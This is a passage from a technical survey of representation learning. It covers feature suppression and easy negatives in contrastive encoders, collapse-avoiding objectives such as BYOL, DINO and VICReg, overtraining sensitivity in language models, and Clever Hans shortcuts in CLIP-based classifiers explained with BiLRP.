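An ordinary dataset can suppress a feature without any artificial cue. Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, reports this in an audio encoder. The system attaches a trainable audio component to a frozen two-billion-parameter model for images and text. Its pretraining data has 888,800 captioned clips, including about 150,000 single spoken words and 70,000 clips of people reading aloud. Adding the speech made the encoder much better at recognising which of 35 words someone said, and worse at recognising emotion.

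Tonmoy then fine-tuned the encoder on two other sets of clips. One was CREMA-D, in which 91 actors speak the same 12 sentences with six emotions. The other had four times as many clips, which Tonmoy selected from existing collections because their captions name an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter. Tonmoy used the same settings for both sets and trained for about 2.6 passes through each.

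| Stage | Word recognition | Emotion recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Before the speech data | 0.133 | 0.348 |
| After the speech data | 0.894 | 0.211 |
| Plus 7,442 clips with fixed sentences | 0.845 | 0.508 |
| Plus 29,428 clips with emotion captions | 0.929 | 0.210 |

The small set raised emotion recognition well above its original level, so the encoder had room for both kinds of information. The larger set did not improve emotion recognition, even though every caption was chosen for the attribute that the encoder lacked. It did no general damage that could hide a benefit, since no score across nine tasks fell by more than 0.009. The information was not lost when the embedding was shortened for use either, since doubling the embedding from 1,024 to 2,048 numbers closed only 18% of the gap in emotion recognition.

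According to Tonmoy, an encoder learns an attribute only when it can't separate the negatives from the anchor without it. It can easily match a clip to the caption "a man yelling, ducks nearby" by the ducks alone. When each clip is a single word, recognizing the word is enough. In CREMA-D, if the 12 sentences are equally common, a batch of 128 contains about ten other clips with the anchor's sentence, and most of them express a different emotion. Because the words are the same, the encoder needs another cue, such as tone of voice, to separate those clips from the anchor.

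### Caption collisions

To predict what a model will learn from a collection, Tonmoy draws random sets of 128 captions from it and computes two statistics that require no training. The first, the collision rate, is the share of captions with an exact duplicate in the same set. The second is the average similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour in the set.

| Collection | Collision rate | Similarity to nearest caption |
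|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 0.556 | 0.971 |
| Clips with emotion captions | 0.038 | 0.827 |
| AudioCaps (general sounds) | 0.003 | 0.804 |
| Single spoken words | 0.006 | 0.759 |

CREMA-D stands out on both caption similarity and collision rate, so Tonmoy tested the two separately on the 29,428 clips from which the model had failed to learn emotion. Grouping clips with similar scenes into the same batch raised the similarity to the nearest caption from 0.83 to 0.89 but left the collision rate at 0.04. Emotion recognition was 0.222, slightly below the 0.231 from random batches.

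Tonmoy next kept the sound unchanged and replaced the 25,392 different captions with 16 that describe only the emotional tone, such as "Speech with an angry tone, spoken by a person". The collision rate rose to 0.98. Emotion recognition averaged 0.310 over three random seeds, against 0.221 with the original captions, and the lowest new score (0.308) was far above the highest old one (0.224). Word recognition fell from 0.930 to 0.903.

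Collisions probably result from the right structure rather than cause it. Two identical captions have the same embedding, so no audio embedding can be closer to one than to the other, and the encoder learns nothing from the duplicates. The useful negatives are captions that differ from the anchor's only in emotion. Sixteen captions about the scenery would collide just as often but would not train the encoder to represent emotion. Anyone using the collision statistic should therefore also check how the non-duplicate captions differ.

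The new captions also amount to emotion labels, so the last experiment is close to ordinary supervised training. Tonmoy concedes this but points out that the original captions already contained the same emotion words, which had no effect.

The evidence comes from one base model and one way of processing sound, and the runs before the two caption experiments were not repeated with other seeds. All the emotion scores above come from RAVDESS, where actors speak fixed sentences, as they do in CREMA-D. Part of the rise to 0.508 may come from that similarity. On IEMOCAP, a test with improvised speech, the 16 captions raised accuracy only from 0.204 to 0.223. Tonmoy suspects that mixing a small controlled collection into a large natural one would weaken its effect, because most negatives would again be easy, but has not tested this.

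### Word order in captions

CLIP's difficulty with word order fits the same explanation. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) gave models a picture and two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose the correct caption 56% of the time for spatial relations and 61% for verbs, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 62% when the adjectives of two objects were swapped. BLIP, another vision-language model, reached 88% on adjectives but only 56% on verbs.

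Standard search tests had not revealed the problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in every caption of two common test sets, and most models still found the right pictures almost as often as before. Few captions in such a set mention both a horse and grass, so those words identify the picture in any order. CLIP's pretraining also consists of matching pictures to captions, with random captions as negatives, so an encoder can do well at it without representing that the horse is eating the grass.

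Yuksekgonul and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP with reordered captions and very similar pictures among the negatives, which significantly improved its handling of relations and attributes. This supports their account, but reordered captions can introduce another shortcut. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) notes that captions reordered by a program are often illogical or ungrammatical. An encoder can learn to reject odd sentences without checking the picture, much as retrievers learned to recognise machine-written passages. According to the same guide, common software breaks ties by choosing the first option, so a model that gives every caption the same score would get full marks on a test that lists the correct caption first.

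CLIP's scores may not apply to newer search encoders. Many of these process text and images in a single transformer instead of two encoders, as Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *Chaos in the Text*. But learning fine distinctions in captions still requires special training data, such as the altered captions in Kong and colleagues' FineGen.

### Search instructions with little effect

Many text encoders accept an instruction along with the query, for example to find an answer or a translation, so one collection of embedded passages can serve several kinds of search. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tested eight of these encoders in *Your Prompt Should Do More* by adding a paraphrase of each query to the collection. A search for the answer to a question should return the answer, not the paraphrased question.

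On SQuAD, a set of questions with paragraphs that answer them, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the right paragraph first for 72.4% of queries. Adding paraphrases of the queries to the collection lowered this to 1.4%, while adding the same number of unrelated questions lowered it only to 68.5%. With the paraphrases added, the right paragraph was still in the top five for 77.8% of queries, so the encoder had found the right subject but usually ranked the paraphrase higher.

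Two of the eight encoders did better at translation. Across the instructions and languages tested, the best score fell only from 99.4% to 95.4% for multilingual-e5-large-instruct and from 98.8% to 95.6% for harrier-oss-v1-0.6b. The other six dropped to between 25% and 67%. Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal this weakness because their collections contain only the kind of text that the search is meant to find. In one such benchmark, a string of random letters was among the best instructions for one of the strongest encoders.

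Myntti and colleagues suspect that the choice of negatives is responsible. In training, a question's negatives, including any mined ones, are other passages, never other questions. The encoder can separate a passage about tides from passages about football by subject alone, whatever the instruction asks for.

To test this, they fine-tuned the Qwen encoder on examples in which the instruction decides what counts as a match. If the instruction asks for an answer, the paraphrase can be a negative; if it asks for a text with the same meaning, the paraphrase is the positive and the answer can be a negative. In half the examples, one of the eight negatives was a text that would match under a different instruction.

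| Right text ranked first | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, ordinary collection | 72.4% | 70.6% |
| Answers, with paraphrases | 1.4% | 47.0% |
| Translations, ordinary collection | 84.4% | 83.7% |
| Translations, with paraphrases | 10.2% | 56.9% |

Fine-tuning on the same data without these negatives did not improve results on the collections with paraphrases, which is good evidence that the negatives caused the improvement. Scores on a broad benchmark of other tasks changed little. However, the negatives only partly fix the problem, and the researchers tried them on only one encoder. Their test is also unusually severe, since few collections contain a paraphrase of every query, though an archive of web forum questions might come close.

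### Irrelevant text ahead of relevant pictures

Search also gets worse when a collection mixes text and pictures, though Sun and colleagues do not attribute this to easy negatives. They gradually replaced the images in collections of charts and slides with detailed text descriptions. Most encoders did well when the collection was all images or all text, and much worse when it was mixed. Adding irrelevant texts to a collection of images did far more harm than adding the same number of irrelevant images.

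They attribute this to "modality preference", meaning that the encoders gave a text description a higher similarity to the query than an image with the same content. If, for example, this adds 0.2 to the similarity of text, an irrelevant passage that would otherwise score 0.35 scores 0.55 and outranks a relevant image at 0.45.

Sun and colleagues point to training data that pairs each query with a match in only one form, text or image. Even if the data includes examples of both, a loss that compares images only with other images cannot correct the imbalance. Adding a constant c to every similarity in the InfoNCE loss multiplies every exponential by exp(c/t), which cancels out of the fraction, so a penalty that applies equally to all images leaves this loss unchanged. Easy negatives cause a similar problem, because in both cases the training comparisons never require the ability that the model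 lacks.

Their method, Trident, gives each query three positives: the image, a text description, and the image with a short summary. All three compete with the negatives in one softmax. If ρ is the total weight of the three positives and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are their shares of it, the loss is

L = −log ρ − (log r₁ + log r₂ + log r₃)/3

The first term pushes the negatives away. The second term is smallest when each positive has a third of the weight, so the encoder can't rely on the text alone.

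The next table shows average nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, over six sets of document images. The mixed collection merges all six and includes text.

| Encoder | Separate image collections | Mixed collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 77.6 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 83.5 | 47.2 |
| 2B, trained on the three forms without the shared loss | 77.4 | 66.4 |
| 2B, Trident | 80.5 | 73.9 |

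Most of the gain on the mixed collection came from the balanced data and the rest from the shared loss. With a CLIP-type encoder, the shared loss added only 0.4 points. The mixed collection is also larger than any of the separate ones, which makes the search harder for reasons unrelated to modality.

### Making the easy cue useless

Remedies for feature suppression try to remove the advantage of the cue that the encoder already uses. Implicit feature modification, a method from Robinson and colleagues, does this without identifying the cue. It subtracts a small constant ε from the positive's similarity and adds it to every negative's, then averages the resulting loss with the ordinary one. In the example at the start of this section, the modified loss with ε = 0.1 increases the push from 0.023 to 0.15, so training continues for longer. But all negatives shift by the same amount, so their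 relative shares of the push don't change, and nothing directs the encoder towards a particular missing feature.

The method takes two lines of code and adds no noticeable computing time. It improved the results of probes for colour, shape and texture at the same time, which changing the temperature had not done. On 100 ImageNet classes, it raised accuracy from 80.4% to at most 81.1%. On medical images of patients with chronic lung disease, R² for one measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615, while most accuracy scores for other outcomes changed little.

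Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, instead chose specific cues, texture and colour, that the encoder should rely on less. They cut random patches from the anchor image, tiled them into a new image and used it as an extra negative. A scrambled dog has the same fur and colours as the original, so the encoder needs something else, such as shape, to tell them apart. An encoder trained without these negatives gave them an average similarity to the anchor of 0.30, compared with almost exactly 0 for ordinary negatives.

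A parameter α controls how strongly training pushes these negatives away. The table shows accuracy for MoCo v2 on 100 ImageNet classes.

| Test pictures | No scrambled negatives | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 77.9% | 79.4% | 75.6% |
| Sketches | 28.2% | 31.8% | 34.0% |
| Artistic renditions | 32.9% | 34.8% | 36.9% |

The stronger setting helps most when texture is misleading, but it hurts performance on ordinary photographs, where texture is useful. Ge and colleagues found that texture matters especially for fine distinctions such as dog breeds. A developer who uses the stronger setting has to decide in advance that later tasks can do without some texture information.

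In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) use the encoder's own embeddings to choose which cue to remove. After ordinary contrastive training, they cluster the data by embedding. They then train another encoder whose negatives all come from the anchor's cluster, so the features that the first encoder relied on no longer separate the anchor from its negatives. They can repeat this several times. Each new encoder may lose the earlier features, as the second proof by Robinson and colleagues predicts, so they join the outputs of all the encoders to form the final embedding.

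In a test that combined CIFAR-10 pictures with handwritten digits, SimCLR identified the digit 98% of the time but the picture only 29% of the time. The staged method identified the digit 99% of the time and the picture 87% of the time. Implicit feature modification identified the picture 11% of the time, about the same as guessing, though the staged method had three times as much training.

Taking negatives from the anchor's cluster seems to contradict Chen, Hung and colleagues, who treated images in the same cluster as false negatives. Both approaches can work, because images in the same cluster are mostly false negatives when the clusters follow the class, but mostly true and useful negatives when the clusters follow an irrelevant digit. It is hard to tell which case applies without labels.

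Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, using three extra stages of fine-tuning on about 12 million image-text pairs. Accuracy on MMVP, a benchmark of visual differences that CLIP tends to miss, rose from 20.0% to 32.6%. Part of the gain may come from the additional training, since the original CLIP did not have it. The four-stage image encoder also has 75% more parameters, and its embeddings are four times as long. The scores for each type of difference vary in steps of 6.7 points, which implies 15 test items per type. On the direction that objects face, the four-stage encoder got one of 15 right, while the original CLIP got four.

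## Training objectives that use no negatives

Training an encoder without negatives avoids the errors caused by false negatives and the need to find negatives of the right difficulty. But in contrastive training, only pushing the embeddings of negatives apart stops the encoder from giving every input the same embedding. If a developer removes the negatives and changes nothing else, the remaining loss is lowest when both views of a picture have the same embedding. An encoder can reach that minimum by producing the same output for every picture, which makes it useless.

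### Full and dimensional collapse

Researchers call this outcome full collapse. In dimensional collapse, the embeddings still differ between inputs but vary in only a few of the available directions, so many of their numbers are redundant.

A developer can check for full collapse without labels in two ways. One is to compute the standard deviation of each embedding dimension over a batch and see whether all of them are near zero. The other is to scale the embeddings to length 1 and average them. The average has length 1 if the embeddings all coincide and length close to zero if they spread evenly in all directions.

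Dimensional collapse shows up in the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix, which give the variance along a set of perpendicular directions. Eigenvalues near zero mark unused directions. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, each with a variance of 1, that are always equal. Both standard deviations are well above zero, but the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so the second number adds no information.

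### A slowly updated teacher

In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) found that a network with random weights scored 1.4% on a linear probe of ImageNet, but a second network trained to predict the first one's outputs scored 18.8%. The second network could not make these predictions by giving every picture the same output, because the random outputs differ from picture to picture. The improved network could then supply better targets for another round of training. Their method, BYOL, turns these rounds into a continuous process.

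BYOL passes one view of a picture through an "online" network and another view through a "target" network. A small extra network, the predictor, converts the online output into a prediction of the target output. The loss is 2 − 2s, where s is the cosine similarity between the prediction and the target output. Gradient descent changes only the online network and its predictor. After each step, the program updates the target network by

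target weights ← m · target weights + (1 − m) · online weights

where m is close to 1, so the target follows the online network slowly. The table shows what happened to ImageNet accuracy when Grill and colleagues changed parts of this design. Guessing would give 0.1%.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete method, m = 0.99 | 72.5% |
| Target never updated (m = 1) | 18.8% |
| Target copied from the online network at every step (m = 0) | 0.3% |
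| No predictor | 0.2% |

A constant output would still give the complete method its lowest possible loss, so the loss alone doesn't explain why training avoids it. Grill and colleagues suggest that training avoids it because of the predictor. If the predictor is optimal, the remaining error is the variation in the target output that the online output doesn't explain. Removing information from the online output cannot reduce that variation, so training should move away from a constant output.

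BYOL's slow target may help mainly by giving the predictor time to keep up. One experiment supports this hypothesis. Without the slow target, BYOL still reached 66.5% accuracy when the predictor had a higher learning rate, which kept the predictor close to optimal.

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which has a slowly updated "teacher" network but no predictor. The student and the teacher each output K numbers, which a softmax turns into weights that add up to 1. Training makes the student's weights for one view match the teacher's weights for another.

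DINO can collapse by making the K weights equal for every picture or by giving all the weight to the same entry every time. Two operations on the teacher's output counteract this. Centring subtracts a running average of past outputs, which stops one entry from dominating but favours equal weights. Sharpening uses a low temperature in the teacher's softmax, which exaggerates differences between entries and so has the opposite effect.

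To see both kinds of collapse during training, Caron and colleagues split the loss into two parts:

H(P_t, P_s) = h(P_t) + KL(P_t‖P_s)

Here P_t and P_s are the teacher's and student's weights, h is the entropy of the teacher's weights, and the KL divergence measures how far the student's weights differ from the teacher's. When the researchers removed either centring or sharpening, the KL divergence fell to zero. The entropy went to 0 without centring and to log K without sharpening, which distinguished the two kinds of collapse.

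A KL divergence of zero is not conclusive, since a student that perfectly matched a varied teacher would also reach it. The average output gives a more direct check. In *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024), the length of DINO's average output grew rapidly without centring, and accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes tended to be lower when the average was longer.

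The safeguards against collapse differ between methods. BYOL collapses without a predictor, but DINO works without one, and adding one slightly lowered its nearest-neighbour accuracy, from 72.8% to 71.8%. DINO needs a teacher that lags behind the student. Its accuracy was 0.1% when the teacher was a copy of the student at every step, and 66.6% when the teacher was the student from the previous pass through the data.

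### Penalties on redundancy and low variance

Other methods put the protection into the loss itself. *Barlow Twins* (2021) compares the outputs for two views of each picture in a batch. Let C_ij be the correlation, across the batch, between number i of the first view's output and number j of the second's. The loss, as *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) sets it out, is

L = Σᵢ (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} C_ij²

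where λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is zero when each number agrees perfectly across the two views while varying between pictures. A constant output has no such correlation, so this term discourages full collapse. The second term discourages dimensional collapse by penalising numbers that repeat one another.

*VICReg* (2021) separates these aims into three terms. One is the average squared distance between the outputs for two views, which pulls positive pairs together. The other two apply to each set of views separately. In the notation of *Radial-VCReg* (2026), slightly simplified, they are

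v = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − σⱼ)  and  c = (1/d) Σ_{i≠j} Cov_ij²

where d is the number of outputs, σⱼ is the standard deviation of output j over the batch, and Cov_ij is the covariance of outputs i and j. Under full collapse every σⱼ is zero, so v is 1. In the example of two equal numbers, v is 0 and raises no alarm, but c is 1.

These penalties compare outputs only in pairs. Suppose three outputs are each +1 or −1, where the first two are independent and take each value half the time, and the third is their product. Each output has a variance of 1 and every pairwise correlation is zero, yet the first two completely determine the third. The eigenvalue test does not detect this either. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* studies such redundancies among three or more outputs.

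### What dropping the negatives contributes

BYOL scored 74.3% on ImageNet with a standard ResNet-50, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR. Its lead was larger on some datasets of similar-looking classes. With frozen encoders, BYOL scored 57.2% on bird species and 67.8% on car models, compared with 42.4% and 49.3% in Grill and colleagues' own run of SimCLR. This larger lead would be expected if false negatives had pushed apart SimCLR's representations of pictures of the same species.

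BYOL and SimCLR also differ in other ways. Adding a slowly updated target network to SimCLR, while keeping its negatives, raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 70.7%. Grill and colleagues also added negatives to BYOL and matched its original accuracy after tuning the temperature. BYOL's lead is therefore weak evidence that negatives do harm. Fine-tuning removed most of the difference on cars, where the scores were 91.6% and 91.4%.

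Dropping negatives has a clearer benefit when batches are small. SimCLR's accuracy fell quickly as the batch shrank, probably because it had fewer negatives, while BYOL's stayed stable at batch sizes from 256 to 4,096 images. DINO's nearest-neighbour accuracy fell only from 59.9% to 57.9% when the batch shrank from 1,024 images to 128.

DINO's internal attention maps also trace the outlines of objects. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports an overlap of 45.9 with the true outlines, against 27.3 for the same type of network trained with labels. This strength may have little to do with negatives, since Caron and colleagues note that such outlines seem to emerge across methods that train without labels.

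### Correct words scored as errors

Many language models learn by predicting missing or upcoming text. In *Does Negative Sampling Matter?*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) conclude that this generative pretraining avoids false negatives completely because it draws no negatives. But in *Language Model Pre-training on True Negatives*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe what they call false negatives in masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words.

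Zhang and colleagues give the example "an adaptive immune system whose [hidden] function". The original word was "primary", so the loss treats the prediction "main" as an error. They counted how often a model's prediction was a synonym of the original word in WordNet, a lexical database. This happened in 6.9–7.6% of training sequences and for 1.3–1.6% of individual predictions. The count leaves out correct answers that WordNet doesn't list as synonyms, and it may include synonyms that don't fit the sentence.

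The two papers use "false negative" for different things. Yang and colleagues mean a sampled item that is wrongly treated as a mismatch, and a masked language model samples no such items. But its softmax covers the whole vocabulary, so every word except the original acts as a negative. Suppose the original word is "primary" and the model gives "main" a probability of 0.5, "primary" 0.3 and all other words 0.2 in total. "Main" then receives 71% of the downward push on the scores of the words other than "primary". The claim that generative training avoids false negatives completely is therefore true only in Yang and colleagues' narrower sense.

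This fault is probably milder than the corresponding one in contrastive training. In other texts, "main" is the hidden word in a similar sentence, and the loss raises its probability. Over enough text, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers use each word. SimCLR has no such correction, because it never treats photographs of two different beagles as a positive pair.

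Removing the penalty for predicting a synonym of the hidden word improves masked language models slightly, which is consistent with the penalty being a mild fault. Zhang and colleagues continued training BERT, a masked language model, but ignored the loss whenever it predicted a WordNet synonym. Its average on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 82.9 to 83.5 for the base model and from 84.7 to 85.1 for the large one. A small model called ELECTRA gained 1.0 point, but only 0.2 when the synonyms came from word embeddings, which gave a noisier list.

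The correction also made the small model less sensitive to wording. When a program replaced words in a question-answering test with synonyms, the share of exactly correct answers fell by 2.7 percentage points with the correction and 6.0 without it. Some of this improvement may come from the knowledge in WordNet rather than from removing a harmful signal.

### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

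Prediction-based pretraining has another fault that its loss doesn't measure. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the versions trained on more text were better. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the version trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in OLMo-7B, which has seven times as many parameters, at up to 3 trillion tokens.

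They also trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. The noise did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. At first the model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, but eventually the sensitivity outweighed the improvement. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, had a similar effect.

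Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a follow-up partly by the same researchers, give an approximation that explains this sensitivity. At the end of pretraining the gradient is small, so changing the weights by Δ raises the pretraining loss by about

½ ‖Δ‖² κ

where κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the change. Doubling the curvature doubles the damage, while halving the size of the change cuts it to a quarter. Researchers call a model with high curvature "sharp".

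The cause of a model's sharpness is less settled. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that this decrease, more than the amount of text alone, causes overtraining. In two models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, estimated sharpness also stayed flat, then rose steeply when the rate fell. One of them, SmolLM3-3B, also began to lose more of its abilities after fine-tuning at that point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and most of their models have only one to three billion parameters.

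The lower learning rate can't easily explain all of the difference in sensitivity. In Springer and colleagues' small models, the learning rate fell to zero in every run, but the models trained on more text were still more sensitive. Longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so the effect of the learning rate is hard to separate from the effect of more text.

Keeping the learning rate constant during pretraining seems to improve performance after fine-tuning. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with one and eight billion parameters at a constant rate. Their models' pretraining losses were 0.071 and 0.127 higher than those of the best alternatives. But after fine-tuning, the models scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher than the best ones pretrained with a falling rate, so choosing between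 them by pretraining loss would have meant picking the lower-scoring models.

Watts and colleagues instead reduced sharpness directly, with a method that minimises the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights. They applied it to a billion-parameter OLMo-2 model for a final 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. The model then lost 31% less of its earlier ability when they fine-tuned it on mathematics. It also lost 40% less when they compressed its weights to four bits each, so sharpness can matter even to a developer who never fine-tunes.

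A lower learning rate during fine-tuning also limits the damage, but the model improves less on the new task. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), a low rate did not fully match a higher rate's results on the new task, even with three passes of training instead of two. Larger models did not remove the problem. All this evidence concerns language models, so it is uncertain how far it applies to image encoders.

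### Faults that come from the data and the distortions

Removing negatives weakens one cause of feature suppression, because a single cue such as colour is no longer enough to solve the training task. BYOL's online network can further lower its loss by predicting any other features in the target output. When Grill and colleagues removed the colour distortions, SimCLR lost 22.2 points of accuracy and BYOL lost 9.1. With random crops alone, SimCLR scored 40.3% and BYOL scored 59.4%. BYOL still lost 13.1 points, so the choice of distortions matters even without negatives.

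Positive pairs still determine what the encoder learns to ignore, since BYOL pulls together views made with nearly the same distortions as SimCLR's. Grill and colleagues note that applying BYOL to sound or text would require new distortions suited to each, and that BYOL may reproduce biases in its training images.

Encoders trained without negatives have done better than caption-trained ones on some of these faults. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues found that DINOv2 was among the encoders least affected by camera traces. DINOv3 identified species slightly better than the best encoder trained with captions or similar supervision. But these encoders also differ from CLIP and SigLIP in their training pictures, their distortions and their lack of captions, and any of these differences could explain the results instead of the absence of negatives.

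With any of these objectives, an encoder can still learn traces that both views share, such as a scanner's signature. An output that records the signature agrees across views and varies between hospitals, so it can satisfy all three terms of VICReg. DINOv2's embeddings also revealed which hospital a tissue image came from. Content that often occurs together causes the same problem, as when an encoder trained with Barlow Twins relies on the people in photographs of fish.

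## How pretraining faults reach downstream predictions

An encoder that responds to the people in photographs of fish can still support an accurate fish classifier, as long as people appear with the same species in the test and training pictures. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its owner. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, traced such faults from published encoders to the decisions of systems built on them.

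### False alarms on chest X-rays

Their main example is a COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on radiology images and captions. To imitate the early pandemic, when positive scans were scarce, they merged two collections. One is from a single hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and covers 1992 to 2015, so none of its scans shows COVID-19. The other, hosted on GitHub, contains positive and negative scans from many sources. A linear classifier trained on the frozen embeddings reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%.

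The classifier labeled every NIH scan in the test correctly. On the GitHub scans, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 scans without the disease. That is a false positive rate of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 59%. Even a rate of 23% would be a serious problem, because a system in clinical use would be used on scans as varied as those on GitHub.

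The classifier's formula shows how the encoder's fault reaches the diagnosis. The score for a scan x is

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + θ

where xᵢ is a training scan, αᵢ is its learned weight, θ is a constant and k is the similarity (dot product) of two embeddings. A positive score means COVID-19. In effect, each training scan votes for its own diagnosis, and its vote counts for more if the encoder considers it similar to x. When the encoder bases similarity on something other than the lungs, so does the vote.

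Kauffmann and colleagues found that PubMedCLIP placed COVID-positive scans close together because of text-like annotations printed on them. The downstream classifier also treated marks in the upper right corner, typical of the NIH scans, as evidence against COVID-19. Negative scans from GitHub lacked those marks, and the classifier often called them positive.

Both the encoder and the classifier's training data contributed to the errors. Every positive training scan came from GitHub and 94% of the negative ones came from NIH, which gives a Cramér's V of 0.76 between source and diagnosis. A classifier trained on such data can use any trace of the source to predict the diagnosis, much as the pathology classifiers used hospital signatures. Kauffmann and colleagues did not erase the text and repeat the test, so the evidence that the text was at fault depends on their method for explaining similarities.

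PubMedCLIP apparently inherited the flawed prediction strategy from CLIP. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, therefore describes widely reused encoders as a single point of failure.

### Splitting a similarity into parts

The explanation method is BiLRP, which Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed from an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from one output of a network and works backwards. Each unit divides its relevance among the units below it in proportion to what they contributed:

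R_j = Σ_k [ a_j w_jk / Σ_j a_j w_jk ] · R_k

Here a_j is the activation of unit j in the lower layer, w_jk is the weight of its connection to unit k above, and R is relevance. At the input layer, each pixel's relevance is its share of the output.

A similarity depends on two pictures, so BiLRP divides it among pairs of regions, one from each picture. It runs LRP once for every number in each embedding. If r_im is the share of the m-th number in one picture's embedding that comes from region i, and r′_jm is the corresponding share for region j of the other picture, the pair's contribution to the similarity is Σₘ r_im · r′_jm.

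Take two X-rays with embeddings of only two numbers, and divide each X-ray into the lungs and the printed text.

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 0.8 (text 0.7, lungs 0.1) | 0.6 (text 0.1, lungs 0.5) |
| Scan B | 0.9 (text 0.8, lungs 0.1) | 0.2 (text 0.0, lungs 0.2) |

The similarity is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.84. The text in both scans contributes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.0 = 0.56, two-thirds of the total, while the lungs in both contribute only 0.11. The remaining 0.17 comes from pairing the text in each scan with the lungs in the other.

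Eberle and colleagues proved that the parts add up to the similarity in networks that use rectifier units and no bias terms. In practice, they also give extra weight to positive contributions, because plain gradients become noisy in deep networks. To check the method, they trained a network to copy a handwritten similarity rule exactly, so they knew the correct explanation in advance. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) points out that LRP essentially makes a linear approximation of the network around a reference input. It also reports that researchers have since applied BiLRP to text encoders.

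BiLRP doesn't require diagnoses or a record of where a scan came from. But it explains only one pair of images at a time, and someone has to recognise when the highlighted region is irrelevant.

### Logos on trucks and people with fish

Kauffmann and colleagues also applied BiLRP to general-purpose encoders and then tested the results. Some ImageNet photographs of garbage trucks have a logo printed in the lower left corner. CLIP based the similarity of two such pictures partly on the logo, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the truck. For pictures of people holding fish, CLIP responded to the face, and the other two encoders responded to the body.

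For the truck test, the researchers trained linear classifiers to tell eight kinds of truck apart, then pasted the logo onto all 400 test pictures. For the fish test, which had 16 classes, they scored pictures with and without people separately. They reweighted the classes in the set with people so that a person's presence no longer indicated the species. The table gives accuracy in percent. All encoders are ResNet-50 networks.

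| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck result is the clearer of the two. When only the logo changed, CLIP was the only encoder whose accuracy fell by more than a percentage point. Wrong predictions of "garbage truck" made up 55.1% of its errors, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. A developer choosing an encoder by ordinary accuracy would have picked CLIP.

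The fish results are harder to interpret. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points on pictures with people and 2.0 on those without, as expected of an encoder that relies on people. But SimCLR lost nearly the same amount on both sets, and the network trained with labels lost more on pictures without people (4.3 points) than any other encoder. The types of mistakes are better evidence of reliance on people. In more than 70% of the errors with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, the predicted species was one of the six that people most often hold in the photographs, compared with 55.4% for the network trained with labels.

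### Removing the features that respond to text

The researchers repaired CLIP instead of the truck classifier. From an early layer, they removed the feature maps (grids of responses to one kind of pattern) that reacted most strongly to text.

| Feature maps removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
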